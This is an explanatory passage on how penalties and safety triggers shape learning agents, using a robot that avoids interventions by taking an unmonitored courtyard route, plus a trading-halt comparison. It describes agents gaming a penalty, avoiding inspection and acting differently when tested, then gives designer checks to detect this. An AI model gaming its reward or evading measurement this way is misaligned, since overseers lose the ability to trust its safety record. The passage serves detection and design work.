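| 10 | 5.6 | 8 | 7 | Courtyard | 0% | 20% |

Once the penalty exceeds 4, the robot moves to the courtyard. An engineer watching only the intervention rate would see it drop from 40% to zero and conclude that the penalty had worked. No penalty on interventions can make the robot choose the careful route, because the courtyard has no interventions to penalise. When the robot had only two routes, any penalty above 6.5 made it choose the careful one.

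To fix this, the engineer has to make the collisions count. Suppose each one does 20 points' worth of harm, so the courtyard is really worth 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If inspectors catch a fraction d of the collisions and deduct 20 points for each, the courtyard returns

8 − 4d

This is below 7 once inspectors catch more than a quarter of them. The engineer can then set the intervention penalty to match the wear, delay or risk that a rescue causes, which may be quite small.

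The example shows that a penalty can do this, but it doesn't show that this is common. The self-copying programs that stopped copying during their test are a real case in which an unmeasured option won. The docking agents had less opportunity to find such an option because the penalised rule covered the speeding that the researchers measured. Before raising a penalty, a designer should look for actions that benefit the agent and that the trigger doesn't cover.

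Making a trading halt more costly does not deter small sellers the way a penalty deters a robot. No small seller can prevent the halt alone, and the higher cost gives each of them more reason to sell before it starts. According to Sifat and Mohamad, Madhavan suggested switching to periodic auctions instead of stopping trade, which would leave people a way to sell.

### Checks a designer can run

A good first test is to remove the trigger in simulation and run the exact policy that will be deployed. The policy's inputs should not reveal that the trigger is gone, or it may behave differently during the test. The test also needs enough episodes. A policy that collides in 1% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a collision, so 300 clean episodes are reasonable evidence only that the rate is below 1%. Similar evidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes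 without a collision.

A designer should also plot how close to the threshold the agent operates. Suppose a filter caps a robot's speed at 50 km/h and the plot shows that the robot spends most of its time between 48 and 50. It may be tracking the limit, or its motor may be most efficient at that speed. Lowering the cap to 45 and retraining can separate these explanations if the motor also works efficiently at a range of speeds below 45. A robot that tracks the limit will now cluster just under 45, while one with another reason to drive slowly may settle well below it. Raising the cap to 55 in simulation is a cleaner test, because a robot that stays near 49 was not responding to the cap.

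The best safe policy often operates right up to the threshold, so being near it is not necessarily dangerous. However, small errors in the threshold matter more there. The equivalent measure for markets is the distance to the nearest trading halt, which exchanges can track even on days without a halt.

Neither of these checks would catch the robot in the courtyard if the simulator shared the sensor's blindness to glass. For that, the designer needs a measure of the hazard that does not use the trigger's sensor, such as a second instrument, damage reports or a person who inspects a random sample of trips. Combined with the intervention rate, it helps to separate several possibilities:

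| Interventions | Independent measure of the hazard | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling, including with the filter off | The agent is becoming safer |
| Falling | Low with the filter on, high with it off | The agent relies on the remaining interventions |
| Falling | Flat or rising with the filter on | The agent is avoiding the measurement, or the sensor is failing |
| Flat | High with the filter off | The agent relies on the fallback or has stopped learning |

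The designer should keep at least one such measure out of the agent's reward. Inspection reports must affect the reward to close off the courtyard, but then the agent has a reason to avoid inspected places as well. Only a measure it has never trained on can reveal this avoidance.
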